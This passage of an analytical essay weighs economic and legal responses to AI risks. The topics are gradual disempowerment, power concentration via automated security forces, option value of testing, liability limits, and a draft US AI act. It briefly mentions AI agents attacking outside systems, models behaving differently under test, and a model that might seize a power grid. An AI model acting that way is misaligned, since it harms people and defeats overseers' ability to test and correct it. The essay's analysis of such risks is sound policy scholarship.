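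| AI replaces workers faster than they find other jobs | Some evidence of reduced hiring of young office workers; no sign of economy-wide displacement |
| Workers' share of national income falls | Predicted by economic models |
| Governments rely much less on workers' taxes | Conjecture |
| Governments then pay less attention to citizens | Comparison with oil states, which points both ways |
| Voters fail to reverse the change | Conjecture |
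| The loss becomes permanent | Conjecture |

An obvious objection to the first step is that economies have adapted to every earlier wave of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people the more complex work, whereas AI may eventually compete with people at nearly all cognitive work. In their simplified model, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Several years of rising wages would therefore fit both their view and the optimists', and wouldn't show which is right. Leicht's two-phase theory has the same problem.

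Workers may lose influence even if wages keep rising. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI raises wages while lowering workers' share of income, under what the paper treats as realistic assumptions about how easily AI can replace labour. Suppose output rises from 100 to 200 and workers' pay rises from 60 to 80. Workers are a third richer, but their share has fallen from 60% to 40%. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in all twelve industrialized economies it examined, technology that lowered labour's share would raise wages. Past adaptation is therefore a good reason to doubt absolute disempowerment, but a much weaker reason to doubt relative disempowerment.

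By itself, Scenario A would barely change labour's share. The lost pay is $350 billion a year, a little over 1% of US output. If all of it went to the owners of AI and output stayed the same, labour's share would fall from about 60% to 59%. The government would still depend overwhelmingly on people who work. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on many such waves of layoffs, with too few new jobs in between.

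For gradual disruption to leave governments able to ignore their citizens, governments would also have to replace taxes on workers with taxes on AI, which may be difficult. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) considers a foreign company that runs a country's AI, charges local firms a licence fee and books the profit abroad. A tax on factory robots would miss that profit, but a levy on digital services would reach it wherever the servers were. A government that failed to tax AI profits would be short of money, but it would still depend on its workers for revenue. The danger that a government will ignore its citizens is therefore greatest where AI taxes succeed, although those taxes are also an obvious way to support people who lose their jobs.

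The closest real examples are "rentier states", whose governments are funded mainly by income such as oil revenue. These governments need little tax from citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, so they can be less responsive to the public. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, overstates the comparison by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on public jobs and subsidies for citizens. Those two monarchies are better examples of relative disempowerment, since many of their citizens live comfortably but have little say in government.

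Norway is the usual counterexample. *Resolving the automation paradox* notes that the country invests its oil profits in a fund that plausibly benefits most citizens, and that it remains a democracy. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, so the institutions that exist when the money arrives probably matter a lot. *Position* accordingly recommends that legislators pass AI taxes early, while governments still have reasons to serve their citizens. The comparison with oil may also understate the problem, because even the richest oil state needs people to staff its ministries and police, while a state with advanced AI might not.

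### Could people reverse the change?

Barak doubts that an underclass could be permanent in a democracy, because workers who lose their jobs can no longer strike but can still vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, responds similarly to worries about disempowerment, arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Pensioners are an encouraging example, since most no longer work but politicians still court them.

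Kulveit and colleagues think elections could continue but decide less. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Police with AI surveillance could stop protests before they grew. Pensioners can vote without working, but their example isn't decisive, since they live in countries that still need their children's work. Kulveit and colleagues describe how voting could lose influence but don't show that AI has already weakened it.

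In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. treat people as too passive. The feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, he says, whereas people organize in response. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The workers threatened today are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than the textile workers were. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union may cushion job losses better than the United States, while China's government has tighter control over how companies deploy AI.

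Jedlička is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of accumulative risk includes temporary recoveries. His historical examples also show that people resist, but not that they succeed. The machine-breakers' direct impact, for example, was mostly short-lived. He accepts that some paths could end in disempowerment and warns against survivorship bias, which here means assuming that societies will escape the next trap because they escaped earlier ones. A failed uprising might even strengthen the existing order, perhaps permanently.

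The divergence between countries is a more serious problem for the theory. A global loss of influence requires people to lose influence in every country, and a single large democracy that kept people in charge could show others how to do it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that such a country would fall behind, leaving the strongest economies in places where people have the least power. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much a country would lose by keeping people in important jobs. Voters might well accept a loss of 2% of national income, but they probably wouldn't accept losing a war.

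### Lasting control by a few people

Gradual disempowerment could end with no human in charge, whereas in scenario D a small group of people firmly controls everyone else. Even if nobody dies, the harm may be permanent, because nobody can correct or remove the rulers. If they hate a minority or are wrong about something important, the resulting abuse or mistakes can continue for as long as they rule.

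Job losses alone wouldn't cause such a takeover, but they could make it easier, since a general strike is no threat to a ruler who doesn't need workers. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, an online guide for researchers, describes other conditions that might contribute. Competition between countries could lead governments to nationalize AI companies, and leaders could then combine control of those companies with AI surveillance and automated security forces. One person or a small group might hold more lasting power than anyone in history, and could "lock in" their values for later generations.

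Dictatorships have often ended because soldiers refused to shoot, generals changed sides or the dictator died. Automated forces could remove the first two problems for a ruler, and AI systems might keep enforcing a dead ruler's instructions. But automated forces can break down or be hacked, and the ruler's allies may fight over who controls them. Every past regime has needed people to enforce its orders, so we can't judge from history how long one would last without them.

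Some people find it reassuring that AI systems have human owners, who would presumably want to keep control, but owning most of the old wealth doesn't guarantee power in a fast-growing economy. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. However, the aristocrats lost to other people, so the example gives little evidence about whether owners would lose to AI. That would depend more on whether owners could still understand and overrule what their systems did for them.

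Even if the owners kept control, everyone else might lose it. The guide for economists warns that people who gain power from AI could use it to resist redistribution. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests giving each citizen a share of computing power that only that person can activate or rent out. Citizens could withhold their computing power, much as workers can withhold their labour, which would give them leverage that a monthly payment from the state would not. They would lose this leverage if the government could cancel the shares, and a government that controlled the data centres presumably could.

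### Telling a bad decade from a permanent loss

If any harm can be a step towards catastrophe, the theory doesn't help a legislator choose between harms. The fraud in scenario F erodes trust, but so does a fake restaurant review. Kasirzadeh considers a related objection, that accumulating harms are too complex to track or predict. She replies that the complexity is realistic, and that monitoring could reveal when society is approaching a dangerous threshold. She also accepts that some social harms have no existential implications. But she leaves the thresholds to future research, and without them a legislator can't use her theory to decide whether to spend the next million dollars on fighting fraud or on helping laid-off clerks.

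Sienicki and Sienicki set a stricter standard for permanent disempowerment. Showing that important authority has passed to AI isn't enough, because people may still be able to overrule the system, replace it or change the rules. This suggests giving extra weight to harms that damage society's means of correcting other harms. Using $3 billion to corrupt election officials would be much more dangerous than stealing $3 billion from households, which is serious but leaves courts and elections working.

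Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also track how many major corporate decisions AI mostly makes, how complex laws have become, and whether democratic processes still affect outcomes. Most of these measures would show how much work and authority had moved to AI, but other observations would be more useful for judging whether people could take them back.

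| What to observe | Suggests recoverable disruption | Suggests the start of a permanent loss |
|---|---|---|
| Elections after mass layoffs | Governments lose office and policies change | Governments change, but policies that most voters oppose stay the same |
| Work done by AI | People can take it over again within weeks | Nobody is left who knows how to do it |
| Public revenue | Most of it still comes from a broad range of taxpayers | Most of it comes from a few AI companies |
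| Police and armed forces | Orders need the cooperation of many people | A few people can enforce orders with machines |
| Court rulings against AI companies or officials | They comply | They repeatedly ignore the rulings without consequences |

No single row would be conclusive. Governments ignored voters long before AI, and some essential skills have disappeared without anyone losing political power. Several signs together would be more worrying, especially if they continued after employment recovered. By this standard, a country with 15% unemployment whose voters can still replace the government and change its policies is in better shape than a prosperous one whose voters can't.

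Institutions can make some of these observations before a crisis. A tax office or a hospital could switch off its AI systems for a week, under safe conditions, and see whether its staff could still do the work. If they couldn't, it could retrain them while people who remembered the old procedures were still around to teach.

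## Why might rare, irreversible losses call for different rules?

If a hospital finds that its staff can no longer work without AI, it can retrain them and test them again the next year. But once a released AI model has helped someone start a pandemic, it is too late to reconsider the release. Economists and lawyers have given several reasons why this difference should change the kind of rule a government uses, not just how much it spends on each danger.

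### The value of waiting

Irreversibility matters most when people expect to know more later. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) concluded that an efficient policy will, in some important cases, restrict activities with uncertain environmental costs. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model using a tract of land that can be developed now or later. Because development is permanent, an owner who builds now can't use anything learned later about what the untouched land is worth, while one who waits can use that knowledge to decide whether to build next year.

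The same reasoning applies to an AI system. Suppose the system would earn $10 billion a year for two years but has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and a year of testing would reveal whether it is. In one version, an unsafe system does $150 billion of permanent harm. In the other, the company can withdraw the system after $20 billion of harm, giving up the second year's earnings. The figures below are in billions of dollars and ignore interest.

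| Choice | Permanent harm of 150 | Harm of 20, then withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 20 − (10% × 150) = 5 | 10 + (90% × 10) − (10% × 20) = 17 |
| Test for a year, then deploy only if safe | 90% × 10 = 9 | 90% × 10 = 9 |

Testing costs a year's earnings in both versions, which is worth paying when the harm is permanent but not when the company can stop the damage early.

An analyst who forgot about the test results would get the first version wrong. Deploying blind in the second year would be worth 10 − 15 = −5, so after a year's delay the best plan would be to give up, which is worth nothing. Deploying now, at 5, would look better. Fisher defines option value as the gain from choosing after learning the answer instead of before:

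option value = E[max(B₁, B₀)] − max(E[B₁], E[B₀])

B₁ is the second-year benefit of deploying, B₀ is the benefit of holding back, and E means the expected value. In the example, the option value is 9 − 0, or $9 billion. Option value is never negative, because the decision-maker can always ignore what they learn, and it doesn't depend on an aversion to risk. But waiting has option value only if it brings information that the decision-maker can still act on.

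Different numbers could easily reverse the case for waiting. If the chance that the system is unsafe were below about 7%, deploying now would be the better choice even with permanent harm. The quality of the test matters just as much. The test would have to catch about 71% of unsafe systems to be worth the delay. If it missed half of them, the value of waiting would fall from $9 billion to $2 billion, and the company would do better to skip the test. Since a model may behave differently in a test than in use, a year of laboratory testing may not catch enough unsafe systems to justify the delay.

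How a model is released can move it from one column of the table to the other. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, but once people have downloaded the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall every copy.

### Learning by deployment

*Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anybody developed the land. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) considers the opposite case, in which regulators learn about harms only by watching people use AI. They learn nothing by waiting, and faster adoption reveals harms sooner. In the example, waiting would then be worth nothing and deploying now would be worth $5 billion, even with the permanent harm.

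Gans's argument is persuasive for employment. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, lists the replacement of workers among the harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. Laboratory tests can't show how many firms will redesign their offices around a new system, but payroll records can once the system is in use, while the government still has time to respond.

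Waiting for more information works much less well for an engineered pandemic, where the information would arrive together with the harm. A compromise is to release a system slowly. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) finds that gradual adoption is best when society can learn about the risks over time. Slow release gives more protection when the harm grows with the number of users. If a system gives bad medical advice, offering it to 1% of customers will hurt about 1% as many people. But if it can guide a novice through making a pathogen, one customer may be enough to cause a pandemic.

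Delay can also do permanent damage. The OECD notes that lost benefits, like the costs of going ahead, may be irreversible. If a patient dies because a regulator held back a good diagnostic system, approving it later doesn't undo the death. So irreversibility is a reason to compare the permanent losses on both sides, and it doesn't always favour caution.

*Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governing transformative AI, applies the idea to the government itself. It argues that the institutions needed to oversee such systems will take years to build, so society can't wait until the systems exist. Training inspectors now would waste some salaries if they were never needed, but a government that waits until it needs inspectors can't hire and train them in a month.

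### Damage larger than the company

In the first version of the example, a company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would have its own reasons to test the system. Kolt (2024) doubts that AI developers will bear the full social cost of what they build. One obstacle is that a company cannot pay more than it has.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses what happens when injurers can't pay everything they owe. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that does $100,000 of damage like one that does $30,000, because either would take everything. Similarly, an AI company worth $500 billion with a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of harm would expect to pay 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. Everyone else would face an expected loss of $200 billion, 40 times as much.

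In Shavell's model, this gap can lead a company to start an activity that isn't worth its risks. For example, an electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions in damage. The gap can also lead a company to take too little care once it has started. Suppose a $4 billion safety measure would halve the AI company's risk. It would reduce society's expected loss by $100 billion but the company's expected payments by only $2.5 billion, so a company that considered only money would refuse it.

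The answer depends partly on the kind of liability. The refusal above assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a company that has taken proper care pays nothing. If the courts regarded the $4 billion measure as proper care, adopting it would save the company the full $5 billion, so the company would adopt it. Shavell proves that, in general, a negligence rule starts to produce efficient care at a lower level of assets than strict liability does. The rule would still fail here if the measure cost $10 billion, even though the measure would be well worth that to society. It also requires courts to know what proper care is, which is difficult for a technology that changes every few months.

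Shavell considers several remedies, and none of them scales easily to $20 trillion:

- *Compulsory insurance* makes a company pay for the expected harm through its premiums. But no insurer could pay out two-thirds of a year's US output. If insurers can't observe how careful the company is, insurance may even make it less careful, because its own assets are no longer at stake.
- *A minimum level of assets* excludes companies that could afford the expected harm but not the worst case. A $20 trillion minimum would exclude everyone.
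- *Criminal penalties* frighten people who have no more money to lose, but they are expensive to impose.
- *Direct safety regulation* can make precautions a condition of going ahead, so it works even if the company could never pay. It is only as good as the regulator's knowledge, and a company that follows the rules still doesn't pay for the harm that remains.

Several bills now before legislators would require companies to take precautions before any harm occurs. The usual economic argument for such rules is strongest for harms that exceed a company's assets, because the company could not fully compensate its victims. For ordinary defects, where a company can pay its victims, liability has the advantage that the government doesn't need to know in advance which precaution is best.

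### Paying early for a catastrophe

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for reforming liability law and making it central to AI governance. He was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who saw liability mostly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrived. His proposal is difficult to carry out because most of the expected harm lies in catastrophes too large to compensate, such as human extinction, which would leave no court or plaintiff.

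In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil therefore proposes punitive damages that impose the expected liability before a catastrophe happens. If an AI system does modest damage in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the company would pay for both the damage and the larger risk it took.

Suppose the same fault also gives the $500 billion company a 50% chance of causing a smaller incident that does $100 million of damage. Liability for the catastrophe already costs the company an expected $5 billion, so punitive damages have to add the missing $195 billion in expectation. The court would need to award about $390 billion after the smaller incident, which the company could just about pay. If the chance of a smaller incident were only 10%, however, the award would have to be nearly $2 trillion, more than the company could pay. The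 proposal therefore depends on smaller incidents being much more common than catastrophes.

It would also require a large change in American law. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his argument, victims must currently prove negligence, and the law greatly limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court suggested in 2003 that courts should rarely allow punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation. An award of $390 billion would be 3,900 times the $100 million of damage. Weil would combine punitive damages with strict liability and with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to an announcement of one of his talks (Harvard College, 2026).

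A company might respond by preventing the smaller incidents without reducing the larger danger. It could, for instance, train a model never to attempt a minor theft without changing whatever might make it seize a power grid. Weil recognises this problem in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He wants the size of the award to depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated, so that companies would pay most for incidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. A jury would have trouble estimating that correlation. Liability can also discourage useful products. A draft of Gans (2024) cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

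### Why a replaced clerk has nobody to sue

Most employers in scenario A could afford to compensate the clerks they dismiss, but they don't have to, because losing a job to competition or to a cheaper method is not normally a legal wrong.

The principle is old. In an English case of 1410, two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a rival whose new school nearby had forced them to cut their fees from 40 pence a quarter to 12. The court accepted that they had lost money but gave them no remedy, because the rival had done nothing unlawful. Lawyers call this *damnum absque injuria*, loss without legal injury. Otherwise, inventors of better machines would owe damages to the makers of the old ones, as would shops that cut their prices to the shops next door.

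An employer may still owe damages for breaking a contract, discriminating, or closing an office without the legally required notice. But none of these makes it unlawful to replace the clerks with AI, and the AI's developer is further removed from the dismissal than the employer. Stricter liability for AI would therefore help the clerks very little.

Much of the clerk's lost salary is a transfer to somebody else, so making the employer pay for the whole loss would also discourage changes that leave society richer. It would still be unfair for the clerk to bear the cost of an improvement that benefits everyone else, and social insurance can compensate her. She can receive unemployment benefits for losing her income even if nobody wronged her. The government can spread the cost over all taxpayers, and it doesn't have to prove which of 50 software updates ended her job.

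Private insurance is unlikely to protect the clerks, because the people keenest to buy cover against dismissal are those who expect to lose their jobs. Shavell similarly concludes that a public fund can pay accident victims who can't collect from an injurer and haven't insured themselves. A replacement income and a route to another job would repair much of the harm to most of the clerks, but a fund for the victims of a pandemic would do nothing to prevent the pandemic.

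### Losses with heavy tails

Insurers and regulators usually estimate how bad a danger is by averaging past losses. This works well for the fraud in scenario F, since a million small thefts this year are a good guide to the number next year, but it works badly when losses have a heavy tail, meaning very large losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore.

In both versions of this invented example, a $1 billion AI incident has a 10% chance of happening each year. In the first, each tenfold increase in damage makes an incident ten times less likely. In the second, it makes an incident only five times less likely.

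| Damage | Yearly chance (tenfold drop) | Expected yearly loss | Yearly chance (fivefold drop) | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% | $100 million | 10% | $100 million |
| $10 billion | 1% | $100 million | 2% | $200 million |
| $100 billion | 0.1% | $100 million | 0.4% | $400 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.01% | $100 million | 0.08% | $800 million |
| $10 trillion | 0.001% | $100 million | 0.016% | $1.6 billion |

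In the second version, more than half of the expected loss comes from an event that happens about once in 6,000 years. There is a 78% chance that ten years of records would contain nothing larger than a $1 billion incident. A regulator who saw one such incident in those ten years would estimate the average loss at $100 million a year, when the true figure is $3.1 billion.

In his 2009 paper *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that when people have limited data about how bad a danger could be, and care more and more about each further loss as they approach ruin, the expected loss of welfare may have no upper limit. He called this result the "dismal theorem". When it applies, the outcome of a cost-benefit analysis depends mainly on the limit the analyst sets on the losses included. Weitzman also mentioned runaway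 computer systems among other possible catastrophes.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem needs rather special assumptions. In particular, people must be willing to give up almost anything to avoid a tiny chance of losing everything, yet people accept a small risk of death when they cross the road to buy milk. This is a good argument against infinite values, but it is less effective against the table above, where the rarest row has the largest expected loss even though all the values are finite.

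### How much precaution?

In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejected the strong form of the precautionary principle, under which a government that can't calculate the expected loss might forbid anything that could be catastrophic. He argued that every option carries risks, so a rule against creating risks would forbid the regulation as well as the technology. For example, banning an AI system that designs drugs would remove one danger but leave people ill whom those drugs could have treated.

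Sunstein does defend precaution in narrower circumstances. His 2021 book *Averting Catastrophe* discusses the maximin rule: choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example with permanent harm, the worst outcome of deploying now is a loss of $130 billion (20 − 150), and the worst outcome of testing first is earning nothing, so maximin favours testing. It would do so even if the chance of harm were one in a billion, so following it everywhere would be absurd. Sunstein thinks it makes most sense when the worst case is catastrophic, nobody can assign probabilities, and avoiding the worst case doesn't require giving up too much. A year's delay for one model might meet the last condition, but a permanent halt to AI research would not, at least for anyone who expects large benefits from that research.

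### Growth against extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has tried to calculate how much danger those benefits could justify. In his 2023 paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, he assumes that AI makes living standards grow quickly but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run the AI. When society stops running it, growth and risk both end, and humanity, if it has survived, keeps the living standards it has reached.

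Call the growth rate g, the yearly extinction risk δ, and the benefit that a person gets from consumption u(c). The expected benefit of running AI for T years is the chance of surviving times the benefit of being richer:

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Society should continue until

u(c) / [c × u′(c)] = g / δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 in the United States today, and it rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra consumption. Jones's main example assumes 10% annual growth and a 1% annual extinction risk, so g/δ is 10.

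The result depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. If every doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, society should run AI for 40 years, which would raise consumption about 55-fold and carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling is worth only half as much as the one before, society should stop after about four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of about 4%. If the extinction risk rises to 2% a year, g/δ falls to 5. Because that is less than 6, society should never start, on either assumption.

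Jones also considers a "singularity" in which consumption becomes infinite. Under the first assumption, people should accept almost any risk to reach it. Under the second, the value of wealth has a ceiling, so in this simple model even infinite consumption would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most one in seven.

Medical progress makes a bigger difference than wealth, because it trades lives for lives. If AI could double everyone's life expectancy, a one-off gamble with a 50% chance of extinction would leave the average number of years lived by people now alive unchanged. Jones finds that people should tolerate much more existential risk when AI extends life, even if they tire quickly of extra consumption. (That conclusion leaves out the people who would never be born, whom Bostrom counts equally.)

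A second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), examines how much prevention is worth. US regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so removing a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. That value could justify spending around 5% of national output a year for 20 years. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of output to fight COVID-19, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In many versions of his model, spending at least 1% of output a year is worthwhile even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. The crucial assumption is that spending reduces the risk, because if safety research can't do that, the right amount to spend on it is zero.

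Both papers are most useful for showing which assumptions matter. Nobody has seen AI make an advanced economy grow by 10% a year, let alone measured a yearly extinction risk. Raising the assumed risk from 1% to 2% cuts the optimal period of AI use from 40 years to zero.

### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they explain that a probability can be justified by similar past cases, by theory or by personal judgement. An insurer can count past car accidents among similar drivers, and an astronomer can combine physics with records of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones happen. Extinction by AI has no similar past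 cases and no reliable theory, so estimates of it rest on personal judgement. In one long forecasting tournament, a high estimate from the AI experts was at least 100 times a low estimate from the experienced forecasters.

A good track record on ordinary questions doesn't show whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster whose probabilities are always correct and another who matches the first except that she never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to tell reliably that the first is better. They also compare some of the reasoning about extinction risk to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of an infinite reward should outweigh everything else. If extinction counts as an almost infinite loss, any probability above zero can justify any restriction.

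Part of their objection is political. They hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A probability that nobody can explain to a sceptic doesn't meet that standard, especially if the restrictions burden particular people, such as those who build on openly available models.

The same two writers place this objection within a larger view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy as electricity did, gradually and under human control, because organisations need time to build products and change how they work. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that more research could show that the true risk is zero. They consider job losses, inequality and the concentration of power more important, because these come from people using AI for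 their own ends.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, disputes the distinction between speculative risks and other risks. Narayanan and Kapoor give nuclear war as an example of a risk that isn't speculative, but the project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites two skilled forecasting teams whose estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war differed tenfold. It also points out that nobody knows whether AI will damage social trust, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as a serious concern. By this argument, the difference between the two kinds of risk is one of degree.

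The group's other example is COVID-19. In early March 2020, some commentators thought a severe pandemic unlikely because most alarms come to nothing, while others noticed that cases were growing exponentially. Waiting for certainty was a mistake. The group recognises that one successful alarm doesn't show that alarms are usually right, and mentions the unfounded panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. It argues that we shouldn't treat something as safe just because we are very unsure whether it is. Similarly, a reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how they can be confident that restricting AI development would increase the risk if the risk is so uncertain.

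A decision may also need a much less precise probability estimate than the critics suppose. In the testing example, the company should wait if the chance of permanent harm is above 7%, so people who estimate 1% and 12% will disagree about what to do. If the harm is $20 trillion instead of $150 billion, the threshold drops to about 0.05%. People who estimate 0.1% and 10% would then both support the year of testing, despite the hundredfold difference between them. They would probably not agree on a ten-year ban, which costs far more. As the assumed harm grows without limit, the threshold approaches zero, and Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about Pascal's wager then applies in full.

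The idea of speculative risk also contains a tension. Narayanan and Kapoor define it as uncertainty that further observation or research could resolve, which is the condition under which Arrow and Fisher found that waiting has value. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the useful research happens while people use AI, as Gans argues, so we would learn little by delaying. That answer is probably right for some dangers and wrong for others.

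### Resilience or restriction?

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. A model writing a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, so they would put the defences in spam filters, browsers and staff training. For biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These measures would help even if AI turned out to be harmless, because people without AI also commit fraud and make weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor also support stronger safety nets for people who lose out from automation.

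*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, is Narayanan and Kapoor's reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI is unlike earlier general-purpose technologies such as cars, which "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses" (Thompson, 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI can be misused, but they set a higher bar for measures that act on predicted harm, burden companies that haven't caused it, or bypass the normal legislative process. They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences or bans on open models. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software for fear of criminals, and that the same technology later made online banking possible.

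They acknowledge that restricting a few AI companies is much simpler than their own proposal. Resilience requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals and utilities to cooperate, and the US government has a poor record of arranging this.

For most of the six scenarios, the two approaches can work together. In scenario B, a test of the model might prevent the attack, and backup generators would save lives if it didn't. The choice is harder for the takeover in D because, as Barak noted, restricting access favours the people best placed to attempt it. But the AI Futures Project doubts that spreading powerful AI widely would help governments react quickly to a surprise. It asks whether financial sanctions on terrorists would be easier to tighten in a world with a few large banks or one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. For extinction, resilience can only work beforehand, since nobody would be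 left to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor are confident here mainly because they expect a badly behaved system to fail in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. That filter exists but misses some systems, given that AI agents attacked outside systems several times in 2026.

The two sides come closest to agreeing about the value of delay. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions can delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only a few months, which fits Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in cybersecurity. They still see some value in a short delay if defenders use it to prepare. If hospitals used a seven-month delay to repair their software, it could prevent many deaths rather than just postpone them.

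## Which policies are proposed for each kind of risk?

Economic theory favours precautions against a catastrophe and insurance for people who lose their jobs. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan included measures for both kinds of risk in a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which they published for comment before introducing a bill (Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Title I deals with catastrophic risk and Title II with work. Because the same sponsors wrote both titles at the same time, the differences between them probably have more to do with the risks than with the politicians.

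### Two titles of one draft

According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, most of the bill's Title I applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, protecting its model weights and deciding when to use or release a model. Frontier developers with revenue between $50 million and $500 million have fewer duties, but they too must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it.

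All of them must report critical safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. They have 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An incident can count even if it hurts nobody. In the draft text from the U.S. House of Representatives, stolen model weights or a failed safety measure would count.

Every large developer must also hire a private auditor with a CAISI licence. The auditor checks whether the company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. These checks must happen every six months, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The draft protects auditors from claims over losses caused by models they have audited. That may attract more firms to the work, but it also removes a reason to be strict, leaving the loss of the licence as the main deterrent to lax audits.

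A company that breaks these rules could be fined up to $1 million a day. One violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, which is nearly three-quarters of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold but less than 1% for a company with revenue of $50 billion. Federal and state attorneys general could also seek court orders, which would probably deter the richest companies more than the fine.

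The government would do most of the work under Title II. The Labor Department would set up a research hub on AI and employment, federal surveys would include more questions about AI, and a pilot programme would track moves between jobs in at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI. The department would also forecast employment in such occupations two, four and eight years ahead.

Each forecast would be a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile, so the public could check the department's record. If the ranges were well judged, employment in about nine of 15 occupations should fall inside them. If only four did, the forecasters would have been overconfident. The department would have to publish evaluations of its accuracy and keep the old forecasts available.

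The draft would give employers one new duty. The existing Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. If AI was a "substantial factor" in the layoff, the notice would also have to describe the AI, estimate its share of the job losses and list any retraining the employer had offered.

| | Title I: catastrophic risk | Title II: disruption |
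|---|---|---|
| Who bears the duty? | Frontier developers | Mostly government agencies; employers for layoff notices |
| What triggers it? | Building or releasing a frontier model, or a safety incident | The Act itself, or a mass layoff in which AI was a substantial factor |
| When does it apply? | Before release, and within 15 days or 24 hours of an incident | On a regular schedule, and 60 days before a layoff |
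| What sanction follows? | Up to $1 million a day, and court orders | None named for late statistics or for leaving AI out of a notice |

The notice is Title II's closest equivalent to a safety report, but an employer can avoid it fairly easily. A manager who replaces 60 clerks can attribute the layoffs to a reorganization, and outsiders cannot easily disprove it. New York State added a question about automation to its layoff form in March 2025, and for months no employer answered yes. The WARN Act also generally does not cover layoffs of fewer than 50 people at one site, so a bank that dismissed 20 clerks at each of 100 branches might not have to give notice.

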